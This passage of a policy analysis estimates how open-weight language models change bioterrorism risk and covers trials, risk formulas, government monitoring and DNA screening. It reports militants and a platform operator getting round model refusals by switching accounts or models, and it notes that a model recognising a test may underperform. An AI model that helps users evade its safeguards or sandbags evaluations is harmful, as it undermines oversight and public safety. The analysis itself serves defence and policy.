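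They also said that foreign jihadists trained selected commanders to use these tools and supplied laptops, while specialist units managed the accounts and passed advice up the chain of command. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves. When a system refused a request, trained members looked for a way round the refusal, asked their trainers for help or changed accounts.

This arrangement differed greatly from the laboratory trial, where each novice worked alone after four hours of instruction. A group that selects its most able members, trains them and lets them share what works may get much more help from the same model. Researchers could test this by giving the trial's tasks to small teams that each include a trained model user.

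Juelich's interviews record how members remembered using AI, which is poor evidence of how much it helped. One former fighter said the group had sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, then learned with the help of AI that 20 men were sometimes enough. After losing so many men, commanders might have reached that conclusion without a chatbot. HSToday notes that Juelich did not measure the improvement or claim that AI had enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

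News reports also differ on when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them mainly to 2023 and 2024, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024. If so, they have little first-hand knowledge of how either faction uses the much stronger models released since.

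For biological risk, the study is mainly evidence about motivation and organisation. Some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, but Juelich wrote that its use of AI "remains conventional", The Decoder reported. The interviews suggest that some terrorists would use language models and keep trying after a first refusal. They don't show that such a group could use a model to complete the laboratory work that most of Hong's students could not.

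### Why comparable use of an open model would probably go unseen

Anthropic found the first of its five cases when its filter blocked a request, prompting staff to investigate the accounts behind it. If the researchers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, Anthropic would have received no such alert.

The same case shows that a blocked user may turn to another model. The platform's operator sent a competitor's model requests that Claude had refused. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator was back within days and began sending biology questions to more permissive models. Anthropic did not say whether any of those models had open weights. Some of the platform's traffic also went through a service that stored no record of the content, so even a closed model's developer does not see everything.

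In one of its cases about conventional weapons, Anthropic describes a user in China who ran another model on an internal network alongside Claude. Anthropic learned of that model only because the user also worked with Claude, so someone who relied entirely on a private model would not have appeared in the report.

A list of known cases will therefore contain mostly closed models even if attackers prefer open ones. A government shouldn't treat a lack of reported open-model cases as evidence that such misuse is rare. It could learn more from evidence that doesn't depend on a developer's records, such as seized computers, suspicious orders for materials, and interviews like Juelich's. A former member can describe a model whether it ran on a laptop in a camp or on a company's servers.

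### What experts predicted

Hong and colleagues also asked specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict how many participants in each group of the trial would complete the core tasks. The researchers had made their own assumptions when deciding how many people to recruit.

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
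| Specialists and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected about 21 successes in the model group and 9 in the other, but the actual numbers were 4 and 5. They overestimated both what novices could do without help and how much a model would add. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments.

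The experts erred in both directions. Novices without a model did much better at growing cells than the researchers had anticipated. Many people had assumed this would be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. Experts with years of laboratory experience may have trouble judging which parts of the work beginners will find hard.

The experts overestimated the danger in this one trial, and nobody yet knows whether they would make the same mistake about newer models. Their predictions are unusually valuable because somebody could check them against a result. Estimates of the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack are much harder to check. Mouton and colleagues found that only 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years had involved a biological weapon, and those 36 killed about nine people. Experts therefore have very little history from which to estimate the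 chance of an attack that kills millions, and most of that history comes from before language models.

Specialists asked about that risk would rely on the same few trials, exercises and disclosures as everyone else, so their agreement would not be independent confirmation. Officials would learn more from how far the specialists disagree. If half a panel put the risk at 1 in 10,000 a year and the other half put it at 1 in 100, the average would be about 1 in 200, which nobody on the panel believes. Officials would need to know why the two halves disagree and whether an experiment could settle it. Steph Guerra's view that most dangerous thresholds had not been crossed by August 2026 is well informed, but it is one person's judgement and gives no probability.

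### A trial that could keep up

Governments could make laboratory trials more useful by running them continuously. Much of the delay comes from designing the tasks, obtaining ethical approval and fitting out a laboratory, and a permanent team would do most of that only once. It could then recruit a new group of participants every few months and measure marginal risk directly by comparing the strongest open-weight model, with its refusals removed, against a search engine and a closed model as released to the public.

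The team would need many more participants than Hong and colleagues had, or a measure that doesn't depend on a few people finishing. Recording how far each person gets would help, provided the team chooses the steps in advance. The team could report the results to officials as soon as each group finished and publish a fuller account later. The team should continue to use a harmless virus.

Trials like this would still not show whether a model helps an expert who is stuck on only one difficult step. Researchers could test this by giving trained biologists harmless problems from their own field and timing them with and without a model. Anthropic's cases included expert users, which suggests that such a study is at least as urgent as another trial with undergraduates.

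## From tracking data to a biological risk assessment

An assessor judging the risk of biological misuse can use download records, scans and leak reports to estimate who could hold a capable model. Tests show what the model could do, trials show whether it helps people, and intelligence may show who might try. Each kind of evidence is weak without the others, because even a model with 10 million downloads adds no risk if it helps nobody or if nobody who can get it wants to cause harm.

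### A simple formula

An assessor can combine the four in an estimate of how many attacks would succeed over a given period:

**expected successes = N × p × [1 + q × (u − 1)]**

N is the number of attempts, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model. The share of attempts by people with access to the model is q. The uplift multiplier, u, is how many times as likely an attempt is to succeed with the model as without it. People without access succeed with probability p, and people with access succeed with probability p × u. The bracket comes from averaging these probabilities across all attempts.

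If half of those who try have access (q = 0.5) and u is 1.4, the bracket is 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.20, so the model raises the expected number of successes by 20%. With 10 attempts that each had a 1% chance of success without the model, the expected number would rise from 0.10 to 0.12.

The 1.4 is the Boston laboratory trial's estimate of how much mid-2025 models helped novices with a single task. Nobody has measured u for a whole attack, for experts, or for a current open-weight model, so the figure is only good enough to illustrate the arithmetic.

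If better download data showed that q was 0.6 instead of 0.5, the bracket would rise from 1.20 to 1.24, or about 3%. The trial's 95% interval for u ran from 0.74 to 2.62. Across that interval, with q at 0.5, the bracket ranges from 0.87 to 1.81, so the model could be preventing 13% of successes or adding 81%. By comparison, if u were known to be 1.4, an assessor who knew nothing about q could still place the bracket between 1.00 and 1.40. A government that can afford one more study should therefore fund a better trial before better download data.

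This conclusion depends on u being small, because access matters more when models help more. Each additional 10 percentage points of access adds 0.04 to the bracket when u is 1.4, but 0.9 when u is 10.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats N as fixed, although a helpful model might persuade more people to try. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, assumed that it would, and doubled the rate of attempts among people without a biology doctorate in his AI scenario. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers nine cyberattack scenarios and finds that AI increased the risk through the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage, with no single factor dominating. If a model with a bracket of 1.20 also led to 50% more attempts, expected successes would rise by 80%.

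The formula also assumes that people with and without access are equally able. That is doubtful for a group like Boko Haram, which reportedly chose its AI users from among its commanders. The formula counts successful attacks regardless of how many people each would kill.

A bigger problem is that the trial's u applies to one task, while an attack has several steps. If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three steps, u for the whole attack would be about 2.7. If it helped only with planning, and a later step remained nearly impossible, expected successes would stay close to zero whatever the value of the bracket. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found that models now help a lot with planning, but that the measured benefit across a whole attack is low and uncertain.

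Nobody can check the full formula against experience. Analysts of cyberattacks can correct their estimates using breach reports and tests on real networks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that N is effectively zero, and nobody has observed p for a complete attack. FAS (2026) adds that variable biological data and the importance of hands-on skill make it hard even to set a baseline. The bracket, which gives only the proportional change, is therefore more useful than the total.

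### Attempts to fill in the whole formula

Righetti, a researcher at the institute GovAI, nevertheless estimated every term for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or a group of up to five causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He put the current chance at 0.15% a year. He estimated that it would rise to about 1.0% if AI enabled an extra 10 in 100 science graduates to complete a demanding piece of laboratory work and also helped people write attack plans that experts judged satisfactory.

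In this scenario the number of people able to make a known virus grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold. This is because most of the newcomers are not trained biologists, and Righetti assumes that a smaller share of them would try.

His 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%, though they had read his draft first. In a separate survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several hypothetical abilities. In all three exercises, such abilities multiply the estimated risk by roughly five to seven. This agreement is weaker support than it seems because the exercises share many of the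 same gaps in evidence.

The Boston trial found no such gain from mid-2025 models, but so few participants finished that it could barely rule out a gain of 10 in 100.

### When counts matter

Before a release, q depends almost entirely on the developer's decision. If only the developer's staff can use a model, q for outsiders is zero and the bracket is 1.00. If publishing the weights would raise q to 0.5, and u is 3, as testers think it might be, the bracket would rise to 2.00. An assessor advising on the release therefore needs a good estimate of how far and how fast the model would spread.

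Counts also matter as long as hardware limits who can run a model. Few people own the chips needed to run Kimi K3's original files, so the number of downloads is weak evidence about q. An assessor would learn more from the number of companies hosting the model, the price of renting suitable chips, and the size of the smallest compressed version that still performs well.

Tracking is most clearly useful while a leak has reached only a few holders, and it adds little once the file is widely available. If 2% of would-be attackers have a stolen model and u is again 3, the bracket is 1.04. If somebody then posts the file publicly and half of them get it, the bracket rises to 2.00. LLaMA became public within about a week, so a count that arrived a month later would be too late for this purpose.

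### Lone actors, organised groups and states

An open release changes access more for some attackers than for others, so using one q and one u for everybody can mislead. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that testers should specify the attacker before they start, much as medical researchers register a trial's main measure. He proposes describing the attacker by technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Some developers already separate attackers by skill. For example, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) separately assesses whether an open model helps people of low or moderate skill and whether it helps experts.

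| Attacker | Access before an open release | What the release changes | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | Closed models that may refuse or report, and older open models | A great deal, especially if the new model runs on a home computer | Trials with novices, hardware needs, suspicious purchases |
| Organised group | Several accounts, trained users, money to rent chips | Privacy, freedom from bans, and the option of retraining the model | Intelligence, seized computers, trials with small teams |
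| State | Its own specialists, and perhaps its own or stolen models | Little for an advanced state, more for a modest programme | Intelligence, reports of theft, trials with experts |

The most dangerous attackers may not be the ones a release helps most. Suppose that over some period lone actors make 20 attempts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and organised groups make 2, each with a 1 in 50 chance. Without the model, expected successes are 0.02 for lone actors and 0.04 for groups. An open release then gives access to an extra 40% of the lone actors, whose u is 3, and an extra 20% of the groups, whose u is 1.5. This adds 0.016 expected successes among lone actors and 0.004 among groups. The groups remain the larger threat, but four fifths of the increase comes from lone actors. These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result.

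States are the hardest to fit into the formula. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, judged them unlikely to launch large biological attacks soon, because such weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. N would then be close to zero, although p could be high. Smaller programmes deserve separate attention because, as Zhang notes, Anthropic could not confidently rule out in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs". If it can help them, an open model of equal biological ability would offer the same help without a company monitoring its use.

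### Comparing an open model with a closed one

The marginal risk of opening a model's weights is the risk this adds beyond that of the closed models people could already use. The comparison so far has instead been with having no model.

In the earlier example, novices had success rates of 10% with search alone, 14% with the closed model and 20% with the open one, so u is 1.4 for the closed model and 2.0 for the open one. With q at 0.5 in both cases, the bracketed terms are 1.20 and 1.50. The open model therefore raises expected successes by 50% over search alone, but by only 25% over the closed model.

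The calculation leaves out a developer's ability to watch a closed model and withdraw access to it, although defenders of open release can fairly say that 25% is the relevant figure. Suppose the developer detects 30% of the people who use its model for an attack, and the police stop all of those detected. The closed model's effective u falls from 1.4 to 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98, so attackers would do slightly worse with it than with a search engine. The closed bracket drops to 0.99, and opening the weights now adds about 52%.

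Nobody knows whether 30% is realistic, and the operator Anthropic banned was back within days. Kapoor and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that closed models are safe, and want assessors to examine how well the models' defences work. Anterola and colleagues include a multiplier for the type of release, which is 1 for a public closed service and may be higher for open weights. But the values they use in the cyber part of the paper are their own assumptions. Casper and colleagues also think it is unclear how much more risk open weights pose than closed ones.

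An open release can also change the closed alternative. *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. If they do, the release would raise u for both the open model and the closed alternative.

Developers' conclusions about a model's risk depend on which models they compare it with. In the gpt-oss tests described earlier, from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the retrained model's results were reassuring compared with the closed o3 but less so compared with existing open models. For an attacker who avoids closed models because developers monitor their use, the comparison with open models is the important one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is useful for the same reason, because it compares a new model's biological results with those of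 12 open models. But if all 12 are already capable enough to worry about, matching them doesn't show that the total risk is low. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with either closed or open models.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts predict that closed weights, protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders would together bring the risk back close to its baseline. The forecast does not show how much of that reduction would come from closing the weights.

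### A risk case for biology

A more detailed risk case than NTIA's template could focus on the danger that an open-weight language model makes people without laboratory training much more likely to complete the practical work behind an attack. The readings below are judgements based on public evidence available at the end of 2026.

| Indicator | Threshold | Reading | Confidence | Who supplies it |
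|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological ability of the strongest open model, with refusals removed | Matches a closed model whose developer could not rule out serious help to novices | Probably crossed | Moderate | CAISI |
| Uplift in a trial with harmless materials | Best estimate of at least 2, with a 95% interval entirely above 1 | Not shown, and the last estimate was 1.4 | Low, because the models were older | A permanent trial team |
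| Hardware needed to run a model that passes the ability threshold | An ordinary home computer | Possibly crossed | Low | CAISI |
| Practical barriers, such as obtaining materials | Experts agree that novices can now pass one that stopped them a year ago | Not shown, but some barriers are weakening | Low | Health officials and outside biologists |
| Intent | Two independent reports of a group seeking such a weapon with AI's help | No public report | Low without classified evidence | Intelligence agencies |

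The confidence level describes the quality of the evidence, not the size of the danger. High confidence would require independent teams to reach the same result. Moderate confidence means good evidence with a known gap, and low confidence means the assessor is relying on evidence from old models or another subject, or on indirect signs.

The assessment of model ability is based on Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to treat Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, as having crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds make biological weapons. Open models have trailed closed ones by well under a year on general tests, so the best open models have probably caught up with Claude Opus 4. However, no one has published a comparison of their abilities in biology.

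A multiplier of 2 is partly arbitrary, but it has a precedent. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic used it as a warning sign in its trials. They report that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as people without it, and those with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small. A better written protocol also may not lead to success in a laboratory, so the case uses practical work. Anterola and colleagues would likewise count only uplift at the difficult practical stages.

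The practical barriers need their own entry because they may fall even if language models stop improving. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes these barriers as still important but weakening.

The Department of Homeland Security could be responsible for the case, with one named official signing each assessment. If any threshold were crossed, that official would have two weeks to explain what that means. The official would raise the overall risk level only if two thresholds were crossed and at least one concerned uplift or practical barriers. Based on the readings above, the level stays the same, and the most urgent task is a new trial with a current open model.

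The department could hold the first review on 31 March 2027 and repeat it every three months, with an extra review whenever someone releases a stronger open model or a significantly improved derivative. If the department misses a review, the level should change to "unknown" so that nobody mistakes an old level for a current one.

### False alarms and false reassurance

False alarms can lead to restrictions on useful research, and officials who hear several will take the next one less seriously. Concern about AI and biology has gone beyond the evidence before. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research available at the time and called it nascent and often speculative. The forecasters in the Boston trial later expected far more uplift than the researchers found.

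Requiring two crossed thresholds reduces this problem. If each of the five indicators had a 10% chance of a false crossing in any quarter, there would be at least one false crossing in 41% of quarters, but two or more in only 8%. This assumes the errors are independent. If CAISI used the same faulty test for both ability and hardware, one mistake could produce two crossings, which is another reason to require that at least one of the crossings concern uplift or practical barriers.

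False reassurance is the more dangerous error, since nobody can reverse a release. A long period without an attack is weak evidence of safety, as Özcan and colleagues caution. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 98.5% at Righetti's current estimate of 0.15% a year, and 90% at his higher estimate of 1.0%. Ten years without one would hardly help anyone decide which estimate was right.

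Test results can also be falsely reassuring. A model that recognises a test may perform below its ability, and Anterola and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for Opus 4.6's lower result. Assessors can also rely too heavily on a single difficult step to stop an attacker. If an attacker can try three independent ways past that step, each with a 10% chance of success, the overall chance is about 27%, but an assessor who considered only one way would estimate 10%.

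### Secret evidence and public warnings

Intelligence agencies probably have the best evidence about who might attempt a biological attack, but can seldom publish it. RAND (2026) argues that signs of an attack may look harmless separately and form a clear warning only when companies and agencies combine them. Combining them requires people with access to both the companies' and the agencies' evidence. These people also have to check where each item came from, because an agency's report and a company's disclosure may describe the same incident.

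Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, as with the White House's claims about Moonshot. The department could limit this by first writing each assessment from public evidence, then recording separately how the classified evidence changed it. Outside reviewers with security clearance could check the second step. The public version could state whether classified evidence raised or lowered the level, unless that would reveal a source.

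The department can publish the overall risk level, the direction of change, its confidence in the assessment, the date of the next review and the closed model that the best open one now matches. It should withhold the test questions, the models' answers, any ranking of models by usefulness for an attack, and the details of which barrier has weakened. It can share the details about the barrier privately with suppliers who need them to strengthen it.

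A public warning that an open model has crossed the uplift threshold could increase the risk by telling people that AI makes success more likely. Righetti raised the estimated rate of attempts because more people may try once they know this. That is a good reason to word the warning plainly and undramatically, and to brief suppliers a few weeks before the public. It hardly justifies permanent silence, because capable attackers can test an open model themselves, and hospitals have no reason to prepare if they hear nothing.

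## What governments monitor now, and what they can do after a release

Governments already collect some of the evidence needed for a biological risk case, but mostly for other purposes. In the United States, these are mainly cybersecurity and competition with China.

### What Washington has asked its agencies to do

The Trump administration gave its broadest instructions in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. It told CAISI to work with agencies that had relevant expertise to evaluate leading models for national security risks, including biological ones. CAISI was also to assess how capable and how widely adopted foreign models were. The administration wanted federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check orders and customers, and those suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*,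 from the Washington think tank CSIS, endorsed the plan's treatment of biosecurity as part of national security.

Later measures have been narrower. President Trump's order of June 2026, which encourages developers to give the government access 30 days before release, is mainly about cybersecurity. On 4 August the White House showed the main AI companies a framework for the testing. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American press reports, companies would voluntarily submit only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. The framework excludes American open-weight models, though an open model that made a large advance might face review later. The White House does not plan to publish the text, and developers may disagree with officials about which abilities count as the most advanced.

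In September the NSA, FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, which is a matter of trade and security. In November officials at the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making American companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to three people cited in a Reuters report carried by the Hindustan Times. The plan was meant to discourage the use of Chinese models by embarrassing companies, without banning anything, and it was unclear whether it had much support. The government might have to disclose its own use first, since one of its websites had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

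| Measure | Main subject | Does it cover biology? | Treatment of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Security and competition | Yes, through model tests and DNA orders | Encourages American ones and has CAISI assess foreign ones |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Cybersecurity | Not as its main concern | See the August framework |
| Testing framework, August 2026 | Cybersecurity | Reportedly not | Leaves out American ones |
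| Joint advisory, September 2026 | Distillation | No | Accuses six Chinese developers, several of which release weights |
| Disclosure proposal, November 2026 | Reliance on China | No | Would reveal which companies use Chinese ones |

Leaving out open-weight models seems misguided, because only testing before release could still change the decision to publish the weights. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment 31 days after the model came out. With 30 days of early access and the same pace of work, officials would have had the results about a day after release.

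Excluding open models probably matters little for now. The strongest ones are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to give them to the US government before release. Testing closed models also still provides the early view of open ones that NTIA wanted. A bigger problem is that the framework reportedly selects models for their cyber ability, so a model that was ordinary at hacking but unusually good at biology could reach the public without this review, whether its weights were open or closed.

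### Who has the job of tracking spread

CAISI comes closest to tracking the spread of models. Its instructions on foreign models cover adoption as well as ability, and National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* cites a government evaluation which found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown nearly 1,000% since January 2025. But this percentage has the same faults as raw download counts, and CAISI's task covers only foreign models, which excludes Amazon's Ergo.

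The White House has not filled the gap elsewhere. In August 2026 it published a national security technology strategy that lists 15 critical areas, with 12 subfields under AI. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights in the strategy's 24 pages. The White House science office still had to produce a separate AI plan, which could assign the task.

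Intelligence agencies may track much more in secret. The White House's claims about Moonshot's internal platform suggest that someone watches Chinese developers closely. But the public record shows no office responsible for following capable open models from every country, testing modified copies of them in biology, and telling health agencies and DNA suppliers what it finds. CAISI could do most of this with a broader mandate and more money. The work could build on existing capacity, because Steph Guerra expanded the federal government's ability to test models for national security weaknesses at NIST before she joined RAND.

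### Britain, the EU and China

UK AISI tests models in both biology and cybersecurity, and its published comparisons of open and closed models are among the best available. It has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release. It depends on agreements with developers to test closed models, but it can download open ones without permission. Its main published measurement of how far open models trail closed ones covers only cybersecurity. It has not yet published the equivalent figure for biology, which planners need.

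Of the four, only the EU imposes binding duties on developers of powerful open models as such. Its AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model poses "systemic risk". If it does, they must also test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The voluntary Code of Practice lists biological weapons among the risks that its signatories must assess.

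For a model like Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion of its weights at a time, the amount of training text needed to reach the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations is roughly:

**10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion fragments**

Developers of large models commonly use about that much, so Kimi K3 very probably qualifies. A foreign developer that offers its model in the EU has the same duties as a European one.

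Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though a recall would achieve little once thousands of people had copies. The law is also weak on modified models, because removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that went into the original, and under the Commission's guidelines someone who alters a model normally becomes responsible as its developer only after using more than a third.

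The European Commission must keep a public list of models with systemic risk, and it can consider how many users a model has when deciding whether to list it. This gives the EU the start of a register, but the list would not show who holds copies of the models.

China wrote its AI rules mainly for services. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover companies that offer AI services to the public inside China, so they do little about weights that a Chinese company publishes for foreigners to download. China's non-binding safety framework, revised in September 2025, lists help with biological weapons as one of AI's risks.

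Beijing may soon do more. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source" but also warned about AI's advance, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). At about the same time, regulators led by the commerce ministry were reportedly discussing export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* said the controls might limit the transfer of model weights abroad. Thorbecke's column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* read the proposal as a sign that Beijing wants the power to stop the outflow but does not plan to use it yet. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November fits that reading.

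Governments share some results. The clearest example is the joint American and British test of Kimi K3 within days of its launch. A network of national AI testing bodies, founded in November 2024, has also run several joint exercises, largely to agree on methods. Neither the test nor the network has produced a public joint assessment of an open model's biological abilities. A shared private test would be especially useful for joint assessments, because two countries could use the same questions and compare results without publishing them.

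### Hosts, platforms and rented computers

Once a model's weights are public, officials can still affect how easy it is to get and run the model. The simplest step is to ask libraries and hosting companies to stop offering it, which mainly deters casual users.

Hosting companies could do better by continuing to serve the model with their own filters for biological questions. People who pay for a hosted model because it is easier than setting up a server would then face much the same obstacles as users of a closed model. A testing body could alert hosts to models that need these filters. Libraries could also remove copies advertised as never refusing requests, although the owners of those copies can always drop the label.

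Limits on computing power are harder to aim at small users. The Biden administration proposed making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, but the rule never took effect. In January 2026, members of Congress were discussing limits on remote access to advanced chips because they were concerned about access to American technology from abroad, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. Renting the 32 chips that Hyperstack used for Kimi K3 would cost about $10,750 for a week, which a cloud company would hardly notice among customers who spend millions.

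Checking the identity of customers who rent that many chips might still help an investigation. It would be most useful while the best open models need a server, and would become less useful as people compress the models.

### Screening DNA orders

A government has more control over physical materials. People who want to make a virus without a natural sample generally need synthetic DNA, and most of them must buy it. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls these purchases the most promising place to intervene, because an order reveals what the customer wants and who they are. A supplier can refuse a dangerous order and report the customer, whether that customer used an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

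Suppliers mostly check an order against a list of known dangerous sequences. AI weakens that check because design software can propose a protein that works like a listed one but has a different sequence. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) recounts how researchers tested this with openly available software and found that current screening tools did not reliably catch the redesigned versions. The researchers then patched the gap. That is encouraging, but CSIS worries that efforts to extend the lists could fall behind as new designs become easier. It also thinks that designing new organisms is considerably beyond today's most advanced AI systems.

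Checks on the customer don't depend on recognising the sequence, so they will probably remain more effective as design software improves. They are also easier to tighten quickly. If a testing body found that a new open model made a class of material much more useful to novices, suppliers could ask every new buyer of that class for proof of where they work.

The United States recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. *Science* described biosecurity experts' response as "tempered praise," in a summary carried by Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. The Institute for Progress counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis. Paying a few dozen more would cost far less than most of the controls that Washington has been considering for AI models.

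### Noticing an outbreak and finding its source

If screening fails, the next chance to detect an attack comes when people fall ill. Hospitals and laboratories can look for unusual infections, and health agencies can test wastewater for viruses before many patients appear. Earlier detection gives officials more time to isolate cases and start making tests, drugs and vaccines. They can do all of this without knowing whether the outbreak was an attack or which model an attacker used. These measures are worth paying for even if the risk from AI turns out to be small, because they also help with natural outbreaks, which will continue.

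The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) recommends using AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis and medical countermeasures. The same AI abilities that worry officials could speed up vaccine design, but they would do less to shorten clinical trials and manufacturing, which also take up much of the time between identifying a virus and protecting people against it.

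Attribution means working out who released an agent. The commission judged that the science had improved since the anthrax letters of 2001 but that the United States was "still not fully ready" to determine who was responsible for the next attack. It also warned that AI might design agents that existing methods cannot trace. Investigators would also have trouble tracing the AI model if the attacker had run it on a private machine.

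### RAND's nine measures

In August 2026 RAND combined responses like these into one strategy, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. Guerra and her team considered only events at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic. COVID-19 has about 7 million confirmed deaths, so this implies roughly 70 million. In a podcast about the strategy, Guerra said such numbers were not hard to imagine, because the 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people (RAND, 2026). The strategy's measures may not be the best choice against a smaller attack, which is probably much more likely.

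The team sorted attackers into six types, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state whose AI and life sciences are close to America's. It found that the attackers who are easiest to block are often hard to deter. An ideological group may fail for lack of materials, but the prospect of retaliation won't deter it. States can get past nearly any barrier, though they have a great deal to lose if others can prove what they did. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra said that safeguards on models might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state programme.

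The nine measures add detail to the four layers of defence outlined earlier. The last column shows what a government could speed up after an alert that a new open model gives much more help with biology.

| Group | Number | What RAND includes | What an alert could speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open models, and managed access to sensitive systems | Little for the released model. Developers could restrict biological tools and data that the model might use, if these are not yet public |
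| Materials | 1 | Screening of products and customers | A good deal, if suppliers already screen and know whom to call |
| Detection | 2 | Real-time monitoring of AI use, and sharing of warning signs | Monitoring at companies that host the model, but not on private machines |
| Deterrence | 3 | Early warning of outbreaks, attribution and rapid response | More frequent testing for disease and a review of stocks, but not new laboratories or vaccines |

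ScholarPeer reports that the hardest of these measures would take more than four years to build. Under the rule from the discussion of NTIA's runway, with one month for testing, 48 months to act and a lag of 4 months, governments would need 1 + 48 − 4 = 45 months of warning. No test of a current model can give nearly four years of notice about a future one. An alert can help governments use existing defences and decide which to strengthen next, but they have to start building the slow ones without waiting for it. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) urges governments to build the layers of defence before the danger is undeniable.

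RAND also wants companies and agencies to pool warning signs. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* gives the example of someone who tries several AI models, approaches several DNA suppliers and buys materials from separate vendors.

Suppose AI companies, DNA suppliers and equipment sellers each wrongly flag 1% of a million legitimate customers, or 10,000 people. If their errors were independent, any given two of them would both flag about 100 of the same people, and all three would flag about one. An attacker who uses an open model at home never appears in the AI companies' records, so investigators would have to rely on the other two groups and check about 100 innocent people instead of one. They could manage that, so open weights would weaken this kind of detection but not end it.

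False alarms from monitoring AI queries, DNA orders and cell culture purchases would be correlated. A working virologist asks models about viruses, orders viral DNA and buys cell cultures, so all three systems would flag her in an ordinary month. The combined list would therefore include many virologists, and whoever reviews it would need a quick and discreet way to clear them.

Several of the measures also lose much of their effect if the United States acts alone. A buyer refused by an American DNA supplier can try one in a country without screening, and a hosting company abroad can offer a model with no filters.

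### Where export controls can reach

An export control requires a licence to send particular goods or technology to foreigners. Such controls can be powerful against closed models, as the US government showed in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department let certain trusted partners regain access on 26 June, and Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. National Law Review noted that officials did all this by unpublished letter.

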